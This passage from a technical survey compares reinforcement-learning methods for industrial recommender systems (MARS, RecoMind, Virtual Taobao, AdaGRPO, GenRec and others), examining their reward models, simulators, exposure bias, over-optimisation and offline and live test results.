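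### RecGPT-V3 offline and live

The RecGPT team tested the model offline after each stage of training. The hit rate compares the categories of the model's top 30 predictions with the user's clicks over two weeks. "CTR" is the average click rate of the top 100 items that the model's outputs retrieve.

| Training stage | Hit rate | CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 0.3050 | 0.0624 |
| Written reasoning added | 0.3508 | 0.0638 |
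| Reasoning compressed into 10 tokens | 0.3462 | 0.0649 |
| RLRF added | 0.3693 | 0.0679 |

RLRF raised the CTR figure by 4.6%, but that figure is almost the same quantity as the reward, so the rise mainly shows that training worked as intended. The 6.7% rise in the hit rate is better evidence, because the new reward no longer includes hits. It is also evidence against severe narrowing of the tags. However, users could click only on what earlier systems or their own searches had shown them, and a policy that returned to their usual categories could score well.

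In the live test, RecGPT-V3 and RecGPT-V2 each received 1% of the platform's traffic. Across the whole feed, V3 raised the click-through rate by 1.00%, the number of transactions by 1.97% and GMV by 3.97%. For direct product recommendations, the gains were 0.98%, 3.10% and 7.51%. Purchases grew more than clicks, so there is no sign that a click-based reward filled the feed with items people open but don't buy.

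How much of this came from RLRF is unknown. V3 also introduced a long-term memory of each user, the product codes, compressed reasoning and a new retrieval model. The team doesn't compare RLRF with the old hit-rate reward on the same model, offline or live, and gives no confidence intervals for the live gains.

### MARS and the choice of pipeline settings

*MARS Technical Report* (2026), by the MARS team at Taobao, describes a policy that works one level further from the user. It writes an orchestration, which is a complete set of settings for the recommendation pipeline. Engineers normally choose one set for everyone who visits a given part of the app, but MARS chooses one for each user.

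An orchestration specifies which stages run, which three to seven retrieval channels supply candidates, and how many candidates each supplies, within 20% of the channel's default. It also specifies the click and conversion models, the reranker, and the weights that combine the predictions. For example, the policy can raise the number of currently popular items from 300 to 360 for someone who is only browsing, or give more weight to predicted conversions for someone about to buy. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters writes the orchestration in advance and stores it, so the live system only has to look it up.

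Trying random orchestrations on users would be expensive. In one live test, the team removed the expert guidance from the model's prompt but kept the checks that make sure an orchestration can run. On Miaosha, Taobao's flash-sale page, the share of visitors who bought something fell by 27%, compared with a 0.2% rise when the prompt included the guidance.

MARS therefore explores in a sandbox. For each logged request, the sandbox restores the request's details and the user's behaviour up to that moment. The policy writes up to 32 orchestrations, and the training software discards invalid ones and keeps the eight that differ most from one another. The sandbox runs the pipeline with each of the eight to produce a final list. A reward model scores the lists, and GRPO uses the scores to update the policy.

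The team checked the sandbox by replaying 10,000 requests ten times each with the same settings. On average, 92.5% of the replay pairs for a request gave the same list in the same order. A feature that depends on the server's clock caused the differences, which were limited to the order of nearly tied items below the top three.

That tests repeatability, not fidelity, because it compares replays with each other rather than with the lists users saw. The sandbox uses the candidate items and live data available at replay time. If a kettle has sold out since the original request, all ten replays may produce the same list without it.

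### Matching purchases or predicting them

MARS first scored lists by matching their top ten items against the log of everything the user clicked on, added to the cart or bought anywhere on Taobao over the next two days. The score combines a hit rate (75%), a measure that favours matches near the top (15%) and the value of matched purchases (10%).

This formula gave a score of zero to 26.13% of sampled orchestrations. On 52.46% of requests, all the candidate orchestrations tied. If a user did nothing in the next two days, every list scores zero, whatever it contains. Two lists can also tie above zero if the item the user bought is third on both, even if the other nine items are much better on one list.

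To get finer distinctions, the team trained a reward model on two months of logs. It estimates each item's click and conversion probabilities from the user's history, the whole list and the ranker's predictions. Adding these up gives expected clicks, expected purchases and, with the displayed prices, expected sales. The software converts each total into a percentile between 0 and 1 and combines the three with weights that depend on the part of the app. Predicted sales above the highest value in the training data add no further reward, which limits the gain from extreme overestimates.

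With the reward model, only 0.06% of orchestrations score zero, and only 0.00015% of requests have the same score for every orchestration. The rewards are therefore dense, but they aren't necessarily right, because assigning each list a random number would produce even fewer ties.

The model's AUC on later data is 0.76 for clicks and 0.81 for conversions. Neither figure measures how well the model ranks eight lists for the same user, at most one of which anyone has seen. The MARS team says it still has to evaluate calibration and accuracy within a single request, among other things.

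The team retrains the reward model every day on recent logs, which helps it follow changes in prices and tastes. Once an orchestration goes live, its results also enter the log, so later versions of the reward model can learn from earlier errors. But the reward model stays fixed during each GRPO run, so the policy can keep exploiting the same error.

The reward model could err because its inputs include the ranker's predictions. The policy chooses which click and conversion models to use, so it might learn to choose the ones with the most optimistic predictions. The team doesn't report this.

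GRPO wastes computation when the formula produces a tie, but it updates the policy in the wrong direction when the reward model misjudges a group. Roughly half of requests would have left the policy unchanged under the formula. With the reward model, they influence the policy as much as requests where the lists really differ, because GRPO standardises the rewards in each group. The formula is also biased, because it rewards lists for containing what users bought after seeing the old system's recommendations.

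### What the denser reward bought

MARS is unusual in comparing the two rewards in a live test. On Baiyibutie, a page of subsidised products, the reward model raised the share of visitors who bought something by 2.30% relative to the formula, but GMV fell by 0.74%. On Miaosha, the share of buyers rose by 0.87% and GMV by 0.68%. The team gives no confidence intervals for this comparison. If it was about as precise as the main tests on the same pages, only the 2.30% gain is clearly distinguishable from zero.

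The team also compared each stage of training with the production system. Before GRPO, the policy learned by imitation and then from pairs of orchestrations, which the team ranked mostly with the matching formula.

| Latest training stage | Baiyibutie: buyers per visitor | Baiyibutie: GMV | Miaosha: buyers per visitor | Miaosha: GMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | +3.12% | +4.10% | +1.77% | +1.43% |
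| Preference pairs | +4.80% | +5.32% | +1.66% | +3.08% |
| GRPO with the reward model | +5.22% | +7.34% | +3.88% | +4.83% |

The final policy's gains were measured in two-week tests, with 5% of each page's traffic in each group. The 95% interval for the GMV gain is 6.18% to 8.51% on Baiyibutie and 4.15% to 5.50% on Miaosha. Three other parts of the app also improved on their main measures. These results include the 5–15% of requests where the system used its defaults because MARS had no valid orchestration stored.

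GRPO added roughly two percentage points of GMV on both pages. This gain can't all be attributed to the reward model, because this stage also let the policy try new orchestrations instead of learning from a fixed set. But if the reward model's errors had dominated training, GRPO would probably have made the live results worse.

If the apparent loss of GMV on Baiyibutie is real, a plausible cause is that the reward model was trained on clicks and conversions but never on the amounts people paid. It estimates sales by multiplying two predicted probabilities by the displayed price, and the MARS team warns that errors in all three may compound.

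## Virtual Taobao and RecoMind: simulating a whole user session

GPR, RecGPT-V3 and MARS all learn from rewards for one response at a time. But a user who has just watched three cooking videos may enjoy a fourth less, or leave. Training a policy on effects like these requires a simulator that predicts each reaction, adds it to the user's history, and uses the updated history to predict the next one. A mistake in one prediction then affects the next.

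### Customers learned from a search log

*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early simulator of this kind, built for Taobao's product search. A customer sends a search request, the engine shows a page of ranked products, and the customer buys something, turns the page or leaves. The engine's action is a list of numbers (a vector) that determines the ranking. The engine receives a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

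Virtual Taobao creates its customers with a generative adversarial network. One network generates customers, while a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from customers in the log. Ordinary training mostly produced the most common types of customer, so the team added terms that favour variety and a realistic mix. The customers' reactions are also learned through adversarial training, in which a simulated customer earns reward when a discriminator classifies its behaviour as a real person's. The team trained a model of the search engine at the same time, so that the simulated customers would learn to respond to different engines.

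The log held about 400 million records from a live test group for which the engine chose its actions at random, so it had less exposure bias than an ordinary log. The simulated customers resembled real ones in their search categories and spending power, and their purchase rate followed the real one through the day. However, the purchase-rate comparison used the same random engine that had produced the log, so it didn't test how the simulated customers would react to a better engine.

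### A penalty for large actions

Shi and colleagues found that a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm could easily produce a policy that did well with Virtual Taobao's simulated customers and badly with real ones. They don't identify which simulator errors the policy exploited. They also observed that the simulator was more accurate for policies close to the historical one, but that these policies offered little improvement.

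A KL penalty would limit the distance directly, but it requires the old policy's probabilities, which the team assumed would be unavailable in practice. Most of the logged action vectors were short, so the team reduced the reward for long ones instead:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the action vector, μ is the length at which the penalty starts, and ρ sets the penalty's strength. The team used μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, so a purchase after an action of length 0.51 gives a reward of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, instead of 1. In live tests, the policy trained with this action-norm constraint led to more sales than the one trained without it. Vector length is a crude measure of how familiar an action is, though, because a short vector can still point in a direction that the log rarely covers.

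The team also compared the constrained policy with two supervised models trained on the same log. One imitated the actions that had preceded purchases, and the other also learned to avoid actions that hadn't led to a purchase. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages from the simulator-trained policy, against 9.6% and 9.8% for the supervised models, and the value of sales rose by more than 2%. The team gives no confidence intervals and doesn't compare the policy with Taobao's regular search engine. Even so, live tests are unusual for recommender simulators. *SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024), which uses language models as simulated users, lists seven recommender simulators, and only Virtual Taobao and one other had an online evaluation.

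*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that in Virtual Taobao, the engine's actions don't affect the user's next round. In the published design, the engine's information about a customer stays the same when the customer turns the page, so the engine can't learn from what the customer has just passed over.

### RecoMind's loop

RecoMind, which Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) built at Pinterest to recommend videos, updates the user's history after every item. Its simulator is an existing recommendation model rather than a separate model of users. The model was trained on 700 million sessions and predicts the probability that a user will watch a video, watch it for at least ten seconds, save it, hide it or exit.

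The state s at step t consists of a numerical summary of the user, u, and the last L videos a, each with its feedback F:

s_t = {u, (a_{t−L}, F_{t−L}), …, (a_{t−1}, F_{t−1})}

After the policy proposes a video, the model predicts the feedback and the simulator adds both to the history:

s_{t+1} = s_t ∪ {(a_t, F_t)}

If the history is full, the oldest pair drops out. Before the feedback enters the history, the simulator converts each probability to yes or no, using a threshold such as 0.5. The reward keeps the probabilities themselves:

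r_t = c₁ × P(f₁ | s_t, a_t) + c₂ × P(f₂ | s_t, a_t) + …

Each f is a type of feedback and each c is its weight. In the experiments, the reward was just the predicted probability of a save.

The policy chooses the video with the highest Q-value, which is an estimate of the total reward from this video and those that follow. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ of 0.75 per step, so a save on the tenth video is worth 7.5% of a save on the first. Training repeats these steps until the simulated reward levels off:

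1. Take a user's state from the log.
2. Choose the video with the highest Q-value 80% of the time. Otherwise, sample from the top 25% of videos, favouring those with higher Q-values.
3. Predict the feedback, calculate the reward and update the history. Continue until the model predicts an exit.
4. Store the steps, then use batches of them to reduce the squared error (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))², where s′ is the next state and a′ is a possible next video.

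For example, if a video has a 4% predicted chance of a save and the best next video has a Q-value of 0.12, the target is 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.13. If the current estimate is 0.10, training raises it.

The Q-network starts with the existing model's weights and initially outputs that model's save prediction, so the policy begins by making the same choices as a ranker that looks one step ahead. In a smaller simulated experiment with 100 users, a network with random starting weights still performed worse than that initial policy after 500,000 iterations. Rewarding yes-or-no events instead of probabilities produced no improvement after 500,000 samples.

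### Simulated and live sessions

Ben Ayed and colleagues compared the trained policy with a greedy policy, which always picks the video with the highest predicted chance of a save. They ran 100,000 simulated sessions, then a live A/B test on 40 million users. In the live test, both policies ranked candidates from the usual retrieval stage. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Measure | Change in simulation | Change live |
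|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Videos hidden | −2.5% | not reported |
| Saves per video watched | +1.8% | −4.7% |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of change on all three measures with live results, and the live gains are statistically significant (p < 0.01). Its predictions of their size were much less accurate. It underestimated the growth in watching by a factor of three and overestimated only the gain in saves, the one measure the policy was trained to increase. Optimisation against an imperfect reward would produce this pattern, but a difference of about one percentage point could also be due to chance.

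The simulator predicted longer sessions and more saves per video. In live use, sessions got longer, and the number with at least ten interactions rose by 4.71%. Users saved a smaller share of the videos they watched, but total saves rose because they watched more.

This baseline makes the comparison easy to interpret, because both policies use the same save predictions and differ only in whether they look ahead. But it also inflates the gains in watching, because the greedy policy ignores the watch predictions. A greedy ranker that gave those predictions some weight might have achieved part of the gains without a simulator.

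### How a half-point error grows

In an invented example, a user watches ten travel videos and has a 10% chance of saving each one, regardless of what came before. Given an accurate history, the model predicts a 10.5% chance. But each overestimate makes the user look slightly more enthusiastic in the simulated history than in the real one, which adds another half a percentage point to the next prediction.

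| Video | True chance of a save | Prediction with accurate history | Prediction with simulated history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Expected saves over all ten | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.275 |

The error grows from 5% on the first video to 27.5% over the session. Suppose the policy could instead show cooking videos, which have a true and predicted save rate of 11% throughout. A greedy ranker would correctly choose cooking, because 11% is more than 10.5%. A policy that looks ten steps ahead would choose travel, because the predicted totals are 1.275 saves for travel and 1.10 for cooking, and would lose a tenth of a save per session. RecoMind's discounting would shrink the difference but not reverse it, because the discounted totals are 0.44 for travel and 0.42 for cooking.

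The result depends on how much of the error carries over. If only half of each prediction's error carried over to the next, the travel total would be 1.09, and without discounting the policy would narrowly make the right choice. Errors in opposite directions would also partly cancel, although a policy optimised for high totals will tend to find sequences in which they don't.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) shows that when a simulator learns by fitting one step at a time, the worst-case error in a policy's estimated value grows with the square of the effective horizon, the number of steps that effectively count. With adversarial training of the kind Virtual Taobao used, the error grows only in proportion to the horizon. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 4 for RecoMind and would be 100 if γ were 0.99. RecoMind's model learns one step at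 a time, so its short horizon helps limit the error.

Shi and colleagues' results also support this. They trained one policy in an adversarially built simulator and another in one fitted to single steps, then tested both in simulators built from later data. The second policy's advantage over random choice shrank faster, and after a month it did worse than random. But this test measured how well the policies held up over time, and it involved no real customers.

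RecoMind's threshold can distort the history even when every predicted probability is correct. If a user has a 51% chance of watching each of ten videos, a threshold of 0.5 records ten watches, whereas a real user would watch about five. If the chance is 49%, it records none. If a user has a 10% chance of leaving after each video, the same threshold applied to exits would keep the simulated user in the session indefinitely, while a real one would leave after ten videos on average. Ben Ayed and colleagues don't say whether they used 0.5 for every type of feedback.

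### Learning from the old model's beliefs

Ben Ayed and colleagues see an advantage in taking the reward from the existing model. Because the policy must choose videos that this model rates highly to get a high reward, they expect it to avoid drastic changes that could harm users.

The objection is that a policy rewarded according to the old model's predictions can't discover which of them are wrong. Suppose the model predicts a 2% chance that a user will save a woodworking video, but the true chance is 12%. The policy receives a reward of 0.02 each time it recommends one, and the simulator may also record that the user didn't watch, so more simulation only repeats the error.

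The model can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a controller that keeps a ball near a line by pushing it up harder the further it is below. In the log, the hardest pushes go with the lowest positions, so a model trained in the usual way learns that pushing the ball up moves it down. A simulator trained on a recommender's log could make the same mistake if the recommender mostly showed comedy to people who were about to leave, because the log would suggest that comedy drives people away. Chen and colleagues note that earlier methods usually handled such errors by keeping the policy out of risky regions, which is also the reason for keeping a recommender close to its production policy. This limits the damage but does not correct the model.

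The reward is also a weaker safeguard than Ben Ayed and colleagues suggest. It contains no penalty for distance from the production policy, so the trained policy can still drift towards videos that the model overrates. Virtual Taobao's simulated customers were also built from logged behaviour, and its team still needed an explicit constraint. RecoMind's policy starts from the production model, but nothing in the published loss keeps it close to that model.

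A policy can still learn something new from a model's existing predictions. The model may already predict that users lose interest after several similar videos, but a greedy ranker can't plan around this. RecoMind's live gain in saves is good evidence that planning helps, because both policies used the same save predictions. However, the test can't measure how much errors in those predictions hurt recommendations, since both policies share the errors and would leave out the woodworking videos.

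A third group, given a policy trained on a model that had learned partly from randomly chosen videos, would help measure that loss. RecoMind feeds live sessions back into later training, which should correct many overestimates because the policy keeps showing the overrated videos. Underestimates are more likely to persist because the policy rarely shows the underrated videos.

### Correcting the log before the simulation

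In *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020) measured how a simulator's biased estimates of user preferences affect a policy. The public Yahoo!R3 dataset they used includes ratings of items that users chose themselves and of items picked at random. Users gave the top rating to 24.6% of the items they chose, but to only 2.6% of the random ones. A simulator that treats ratings of self-chosen items as typical will therefore produce users who like far too many items.

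Their correction weights each logged rating by one divided by its probability of appearing in the log. If users record half of their top ratings and one in twenty of their lowest, each top rating gets a weight of 2 and each lowest rating a weight of 20. The team trained one policy in a simulator with this correction and another in one without it, then tested both in a third simulator built from the random ratings.

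The policy trained in the uncorrected simulator collected more clicks throughout training but fewer in most test comparisons, so the simulator with the higher reward usually produced the worse policy. One comparison on Yahoo!R3 showed no significant difference, probably because the policies could choose only from the few randomly selected items each user had rated.

In synthetic data with little bias, the correction made policies worse over ten recommendations, apparently because the large weights exaggerated the influence of a few low ratings. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) adds that the probabilities are hard to estimate and that unrecorded influences on users' behaviour can distort them. Reweighting also can't help if the old system had no chance of showing a user a certain item, such as a woodworking video, because the user's rating of it was never recorded.

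Huang and colleagues had no live test, and few outsiders can repeat even their offline test. According to *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022), only two public datasets had a randomly sampled test set. The larger, Yahoo!R3, covers 1,000 items, while RecoMind's model was trained on 100 million videos.

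## AdaGRPO: where the production ranker's scores cannot be trusted

Huang and colleagues corrected the log before building a simulator from it. AdaGRPO leaves the production ranker's errors uncorrected and uses its scores on only some of the training examples. Xu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, designed the method for a policy that generates item codes at the retrieval stage. The reward is the click score from the production ranker, which has an AUC of about 0.76.

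### An error that varies from sample to sample

A training sample here consists of one user's history and the target, which is the item she chose next.

The ranker's error differs between samples because exposure bias gives it far more data on some items than on others. It may have millions of impressions of a popular cordless drill and almost none of a new hand plane. If a woodworker buys the hand plane, the ranker may score the drill higher, and GRPO then pushes the policy away from the item she wanted. The same ranker may correctly order two popular phone cases for another shopper.

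Xu and colleagues also describe a problem with easy samples, where the policy already ranks the target near the top. The candidates' rewards are then close together, and the differences are mostly noise. Xu and colleagues expect the advantages in such a group to shrink towards zero. But GRPO standardises the rewards in each group, so the noise could do more harm than they suggest.

### When the ranker helped

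To find out where the ranker's scores were useful, Xu and colleagues generated 50 or 128 candidates for each user in a held-out set. They ordered the candidates once by the policy's probabilities and once by the ranker's scores, then compared the target's position in the two lists. A sample counted as hard if the policy put the target outside the top third. A stricter group contained only the hard samples that passed a reliability test, described below.

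The figures for easy samples in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| Samples | Candidates | Share of samples | Target's position, policy's order | Target's position, ranker's order | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 100% | 15.79 | 15.31 | +0.48 |
| Easy | 50 | 57.8% | 5.4 | 12.9 | −7.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 42.2% | 30.07 | 18.66 | +11.41 |
| Hard and reliable | 50 | 11.6% | not reported | not reported | +23.24 |
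| All | 128 | 100% | 35.57 | 35.86 | −0.28 |
| Easy | 128 | 66.1% | 14.3 | 30.5 | −16.2 |
| Hard | 128 | 33.9% | 77.09 | 46.33 | +30.77 |
| Hard and reliable | 128 | 13.4% | not reported | not reported | +59.93 |

Across all samples, the ranker made almost no difference. It helped on hard samples and hurt on easy ones, where the averages imply a substantial loss of 7.5 places with 50 candidates and 16.2 with 128. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on easy samples as "near-zero or negative".

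However, the ranker was more accurate on the easy samples. With 50 candidates, it put the target in position 12.9 on average, compared with 18.7 on the hard ones. It made the order of the easy samples worse only because the policy was even more accurate on them. The split therefore identifies the samples where the policy is weak, which aren't necessarily those where the ranker is good.

Part of the gain on hard samples also comes from how they were chosen. A random order would put the target in position 25.5 on average, 4.6 places better than the policy did. The ranker put the target about seven places better than a random order would, so it did add information.

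The gain in the strictest group is weaker evidence. With 50 candidates, a sample is in this group only if the policy put the target below position 16 and the ranker put it in the top 16. Every sample in the group must therefore show a gain, however good or bad the ranker is elsewhere.

### The sample-level clip

AdaGRPO trains on every sample with a supervised loss, and adds the reward-driven loss only when a sample passes two tests. The supervised loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the target's codes. If the policy gives three successive codes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the target's probability is 0.02 and the loss is 3.9. Training lowers this loss by making the target more likely. The full loss for a sample is

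L = L_NLL + λ × α × L_GRPO

L_NLL is the supervised loss and L_GRPO is the ordinary GRPO loss computed from the ranker's scores. The constant λ sets the strength of the reward-driven part, and α is either 1 or 0. With the published settings, the software works out α as follows:

1. The policy samples 50 candidates, and the ranker scores them.
2. The software adds the target and sorts all 51 items by the policy's probability, adjusted for length. The sample passes the difficulty test if the target comes 17th or lower.
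3. The software picks five distractors, which are candidates that the policy generated for other users in the same batch. The ranker scores them and the target as if for this user.
4. The software sorts all 56 items by the ranker's score. The sample passes the reliability test if the target is in the top 16 and all five distractors are 46th or lower.
5. If the sample passes both tests, α is 1. Otherwise it is 0, and only the supervised loss remains.

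Xu and colleagues call this a sample-level clip, by analogy with GRPO's own clipping, but it can remove a sample's reward-driven update altogether.

Here are two invented samples, one from a camper who bought a stove and one from the woodworker.

| | Camping stove | Hand plane |
|---|---|---|
| Target's position in the policy's order | 23rd of 51 | 30th of 51 |
| Difficulty test | Pass | Pass |
| Target's position in the ranker's order | 4th of 56 | 27th of 56 |
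| Distractors' positions | 47, 49, 52, 54, 56 | 48, 50, 51, 53, 55 |
| Reliability test | Pass | Fail |
| α | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | L_NLL + λ × L_GRPO | L_NLL |

The ranker would have steered the policy towards the wrong items for the woodworker, so the clip removes its influence, but the supervised loss still makes the hand plane more likely. The stove would also have failed if one distractor had been a popular phone charger in 40th place.

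Passing the reliability test is some evidence that the ranker's scores reflect what a user wants, because random scores would pass less than once in 25,000 samples. But the distractors are easy to reject, since most were generated for people with different interests. In GRPO, the ranker has to compare 50 candidates that all suit the same user. Three of those candidates scored above the stove, so they get the largest advantages. If the ranker overestimated one of them, neither test will detect it.

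### Offline results

Xu and colleagues trained on about 175,000 sequences from one week and tested on the following two weeks. They kept the training set small partly because a larger one had caused over-optimisation under standard GRPO, with a sharp fall in the hit rate. They don't yet have a robust remedy, so AdaGRPO remains untested at the scale where the problem was worst.

The table gives results at the end of training. HR@10 is the share of users whose next item was among the policy's top ten candidates, and HR@50 is the same for the top fifty. Invalid codes match no real item.

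| Training method | HR@10 | HR@50 | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| GRPO with a supervised term | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, difficulty test only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
| AdaGRPO, both tests | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the ranker's click score for the top ten candidates from 0.198 to 0.216 while the hit rate fell, which is over-optimisation as measured against the log. GRPO with a supervised term raised the click score further, to 0.239, but left HR@10 almost unchanged.

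AdaGRPO had the best hit rates, but most of its advantage came from the difficulty test. It beat the fixed mixture by 0.57 percentage points on HR@10, of which the difficulty test accounts for 0.42 and the reliability test for 0.15. AdaGRPO also didn't stop the decline entirely. Its HR@10 rose to 12.18% partway through training, then lost nearly half of that gain by the end.

A second set of results casts doubt on the size of the improvement. Xu and colleagues split the test set into five equal groups by difficulty and reported HR@10 at the final checkpoint for each. AdaGRPO beat the fixed mixture by 0.17 points in the third and fourth groups and lost by 0.15 in the easiest. Because the groups are equal in size, their average should match the overall result, but it puts AdaGRPO ahead by only 0.05 points, about a tenth of the 0.57-point lead in the main table. Xu and colleagues don't explain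 the discrepancy.

### Better scores, flat engagement

JD.com tested both methods live in March. The main metric was effective item page views (IPV). The survey *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) defines IPV as the number of items users click, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how effective views differ from "strict" ones. UCTR is their label for click-through rate. They also counted how many narrow product categories users saw and clicked on. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (p < 0.05).

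| Method and test dates | Effective IPV | Strict IPV | UCTR | Dwell time | Categories shown | Categories clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a supervised term, 1–15 March | +0.09% | +0.14% | −0.09% | +0.01% | +0.14%* | +0.16%* |
| AdaGRPO, 24–31 March | +0.43%* | +0.35%* | +0.27%* | +0.23%* | +0.25%* | +0.28%* |

The fixed mixture raised the ranker's click score by about a fifth offline, but live engagement hardly changed. The ranker may have overestimated the candidates the policy had learned to generate. Or other retrieval channels may already have been supplying similar items, in which case even accurate scores would have brought little improvement. The hit rate, which also barely changed, was a better predictor of live engagement here than the click score, but two live tests are too few to establish a pattern.

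The tests don't show that AdaGRPO is better than the fixed mixture. They ran in different weeks and for different lengths of time, each against the then-current production system, and Xu and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. One result was significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. If both estimates for effective IPV had a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, AdaGRPO's gain would be distinguishable from zero, but its 0.34-point lead over the fixed mixture would not, because the margin on that lead would be nearly 0.6 points. A test that ran both methods at the same time against one control would settle the question.

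### GenRec's relevance gate

*GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related precaution in a generative model for the homepage feed of JD.com's shopping app. The two papers share four authors, and both systems come from JD.com. Xu and colleagues don't say which part of the platform they used, so it's unclear whether it was the same feed.

GenRec's reward model gives each candidate a preference score between 0 and 1. Zou and colleagues found that the policy could earn reward with valid codes for items that had nothing to do with the user's interests. They therefore multiply the score by a gate:

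r = G × r_pref, where G = 1 if s > τ and 0 otherwise

GenRec calls this a relevance gate. It describes τ as a small constant but doesn't define the score s. After the gate is applied, the reward for any item the user clicked or ordered rises to the highest in the group. Suppose four candidates have preference scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. If the first fails the gate and the user clicked on the last, the rewards become 0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. AdaGRPO would either keep or discard the reward-driven update for the whole group, whereas GenRec can reject one candidate and still learn from the others.

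GenRec's training also includes a supervised term. Offline, the full method raised HR@50 from 71.92% to 74.38%. Without the gate, HR@50 fell to 70.16%, although the reward for the top candidate was higher than before reinforcement learning (0.1067 against 0.1027). The policy without the gate produced fewer invalid codes than the one with it (1.96% against 2.68%), which fits the explanation that it was learning to generate real but irrelevant items.

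In a month-long live test, the supervised model and the fully trained model each received 10% of traffic. Compared with the existing system, the supervised model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%, and the fully trained model raised them by 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the gain came from the supervised model, and reinforcement learning added about 0.9% to clicks and 1.3% to transactions. Zou and colleagues report that both models significantly beat the existing system, but they don't report whether the difference between the two was significant. No live group used the reward without the gate, so the gate's contribution to sales is unknown.

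Even an accurate click score leaves out what happens after the current page. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *DEGR* that the highest predicted click rate on a page at JD.com was strongly related to clicks on that page but essentially unrelated to later clicks. They added a reward for continued browsing, weighted more heavily when the available items looked poor. A reliability test based on clicks can't detect this gap between the score and later behaviour.

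### What the clip gives up

AdaGRPO checks the ranker's scores against the user's recorded choice. Exposure bias affects that choice too, so samples are more likely to pass the check in areas that earlier systems covered well. With 50 candidates, about 88% of the samples in the stratified analysis would have had only the supervised loss. The policy can still learn from the woodworker's hand plane, and the codes the plane shares with similar tools may help the policy recommend those tools. But with only the supervised loss, the policy gets no reward for proposing a chisel that nobody has shown her.

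The reliability test also discards some useful guidance. Judging by the published averages, on the hard samples the test rejected, the ranker still moved the target up by about 7 places with 50 candidates and 12 with 128. A random order would have produced some of that gain, and the analysis used beam search whereas training uses random sampling, so the test may discard less useful guidance during training than these figures suggest.

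The live category counts show no sign that AdaGRPO narrowed recommendations. But they also rose significantly with the fixed mixture, so the increase can't be due to the clip alone. An eight-day test is too short to show whether new and obscure items gradually disappear, and a policy can cover more categories while recommending only the most popular items in each.

In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of narrowing on public Amazon data. They used a model trained on purchase histories as the reward for GRPO and counted how many different items the policy ranked first for at least one user. In four experiments, that number fell by 36–80%. In one of them it fell from 1,317 to 837, but HR@10, the standard accuracy measure, would not have revealed the problem because it only fell from 8.51% to 8.43%.

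The cause was partly an error common to all users. Li and colleagues split each score into the item's average score across users and the current user's deviation from it. Training on the averages alone put only 32 different items in first place, while training on the deviations put 1,830 there. Suppose a phone charger scores 4.2 for the woodworker and 4.0 on average, while a chisel scores 2.5 for her and 1.0 on average. Subtracting the averages puts the chisel ahead, 1.5 to 0.2. This correction slightly reduced accuracy in the same experiment, where HR@10 fell to 8.13%, and Li and colleagues did not run a live test.

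AdaGRPO's distractors partly protect against this shared error, because a charger that scores well for everyone may be drawn as a distractor and make the sample fail. But if the charger is one of the 50 candidates, it can still receive a high reward on a sample that passes. Subtracting each item's average score would address that case and could be combined with the clip.

A less drastic option is to vary the strength of the training signal. *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) penalises confident mistakes differently from tentative ones, to give the policy more room to explore. *WeGR* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ranker's scores altogether, partly because of exposure bias. It rewards a search model for matching first the opening code and later the full code of an item the user clicked or ordered. This makes rewards more frequent, but the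 model is still rewarded only for matching the log.

None of these methods can establish whether the woodworker would like the chisel, because that requires showing it to her. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a three-month live study on a short-video platform with billions of users. Deliberately recommending videos the system was uncertain about gave new and obscure videos more exposure, and the resulting change in the available catalogue improved users' long-term experience. AdaGRPO could use outcomes from a small amount of such traffic to correct the ranker where it is now unreliable, and more samples would then pass the test.

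## OneTrans-GSR: higher simulated reward, smaller live gain

AdaGRPO ignores the ranker's scores on samples where they look unreliable. Another response is to average several reward models so that their errors partly cancel. *OneTrans-GSR* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, TikTok's owner, did this for a policy that assembles pages in an e-commerce service. In one live test, the company compared a policy trained on a single reward model with one trained on three. The policy with the larger simulated gain in sales had the smaller live gain.

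### Scoring a whole slate

The policy builds each slate from product cards, short videos, livestreams and ads. Earlier stages supply the candidates, and the policy picks them one at a time, taking its previous picks into account. It samples 32 slates for each request and serves the one it gives the highest probability. The system it replaced used several generators to propose slates and a live evaluator to choose between them. The new system evaluates slates only during training, so it can use reward models that would be too slow for live use.

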